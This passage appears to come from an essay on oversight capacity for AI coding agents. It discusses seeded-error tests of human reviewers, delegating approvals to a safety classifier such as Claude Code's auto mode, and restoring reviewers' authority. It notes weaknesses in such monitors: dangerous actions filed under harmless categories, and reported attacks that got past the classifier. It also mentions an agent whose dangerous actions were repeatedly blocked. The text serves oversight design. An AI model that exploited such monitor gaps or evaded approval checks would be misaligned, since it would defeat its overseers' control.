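An employer needs less evidence about each reviewer to remove a kind of decision from all of them, because it can combine their results. Suppose 20 reviewers each see one seeded error per workday, spread evenly over five kinds of decision. Together they produce 20 verdicts a week on each kind, enough to estimate their average catch rate for that kind to within ten percentage points in about four weeks. The same estimate for one reviewer would take well over a year.

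This approach also reduces the reviewers' workload and leaves them in charge of the decisions they judge well. *Oversight Has a Capacity* proposes that people should be able to delegate particular categories of decision to a guard once measurements justify it, and take them back later. Claude Code allows something similar. According to Anthropic, a user can write a rule that always requires a person's approval for certain tools, even in the mode that otherwise skips every check. Deleting important folders also requires a person's approval by default. A company could therefore let the classifier handle routine commands and keep human sign-off for production databases.

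The weakness is that people have to define the categories, and a dangerous action may fall into one considered harmless. For example, a category for routine file copying could include copying customer records to a public website. For this reason, Anthropic's classifier now checks whether the destination of shared code is public or private.

Withdrawing the power to approve actions from everyone is the easiest change to justify statistically, but also the hardest to correct. A thousand verdicts are enough to show that one system outperforms the average person. But people's errors vary, while a single classifier makes the same mistake wherever the same situation arises. A developer who approves a disguised command usually damages only her own project, whereas a classifier that misses it exposes every user, and an attacker who finds the flaw can use it repeatedly. Apollo Research, an AI safety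 company that tested auto mode for Anthropic, found attacks that got past it. Anthropic's changes reduced the miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%.

If the company withdraws its reviewers' influence completely and lets the classifier decide everything, it also stops collecting human verdicts. It then can't tell whether its reviewers have improved, or whether a new agent makes mistakes that people would catch more easily than the classifier does.

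### Giving authority back

Restoring a tired reviewer's authority should be simple. If she misses errors late in the day, she can have full sign-off again the next morning, with a limit on how many cases she reviews. Planting errors at the start and end of her queue would show whether the limit is low enough.

A reviewer who lost her sign-off because of poor judgement needs new evidence to regain it, and the scoring rule must let that evidence count. Under RepVote's equal credit, an agent with five false reports needs ten correct ones to return to its starting reputation. If false reports count three times as much, it needs 30, and under the growing penalty it needs 90. At one seeded error a day, a reviewer would need more than four months without a miss to reach 90. The typical reviewer could never do this, so a penalty the employer meant to be temporary would become permanent.

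A fresh test after retraining is fairer. The reviewer could judge real actions and seeded errors while a colleague makes the final decisions, then regain her sign-off authority when she meets the standard for new reviewers. If she also lost the power to reject actions, the employer can restore that first and her power to approve dangerous actions last. The employer should set the standard before the test begins, or it may be tempted to raise it for someone whose rejections it found inconvenient.

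Before returning a kind of decision to human reviewers, a company needs to compare how well people and the classifier catch the same errors. A company with 20 reviewers could have each of them approve actions by hand in one short session every two weeks, with one seeded error per session, and give the same errors to the classifier. That produces about 520 human verdicts a year, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about four percentage points. The sessions also give people the regular practice that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The company should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the agent or the classifier, because either change could reverse the result.

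The sessions would matter most when a user regains authority without warning. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval when the classifier keeps blocking the agent's actions. She may not have read a command for weeks, and the first one she sees comes from an agent that has just tried several actions the classifier blocked as dangerous.
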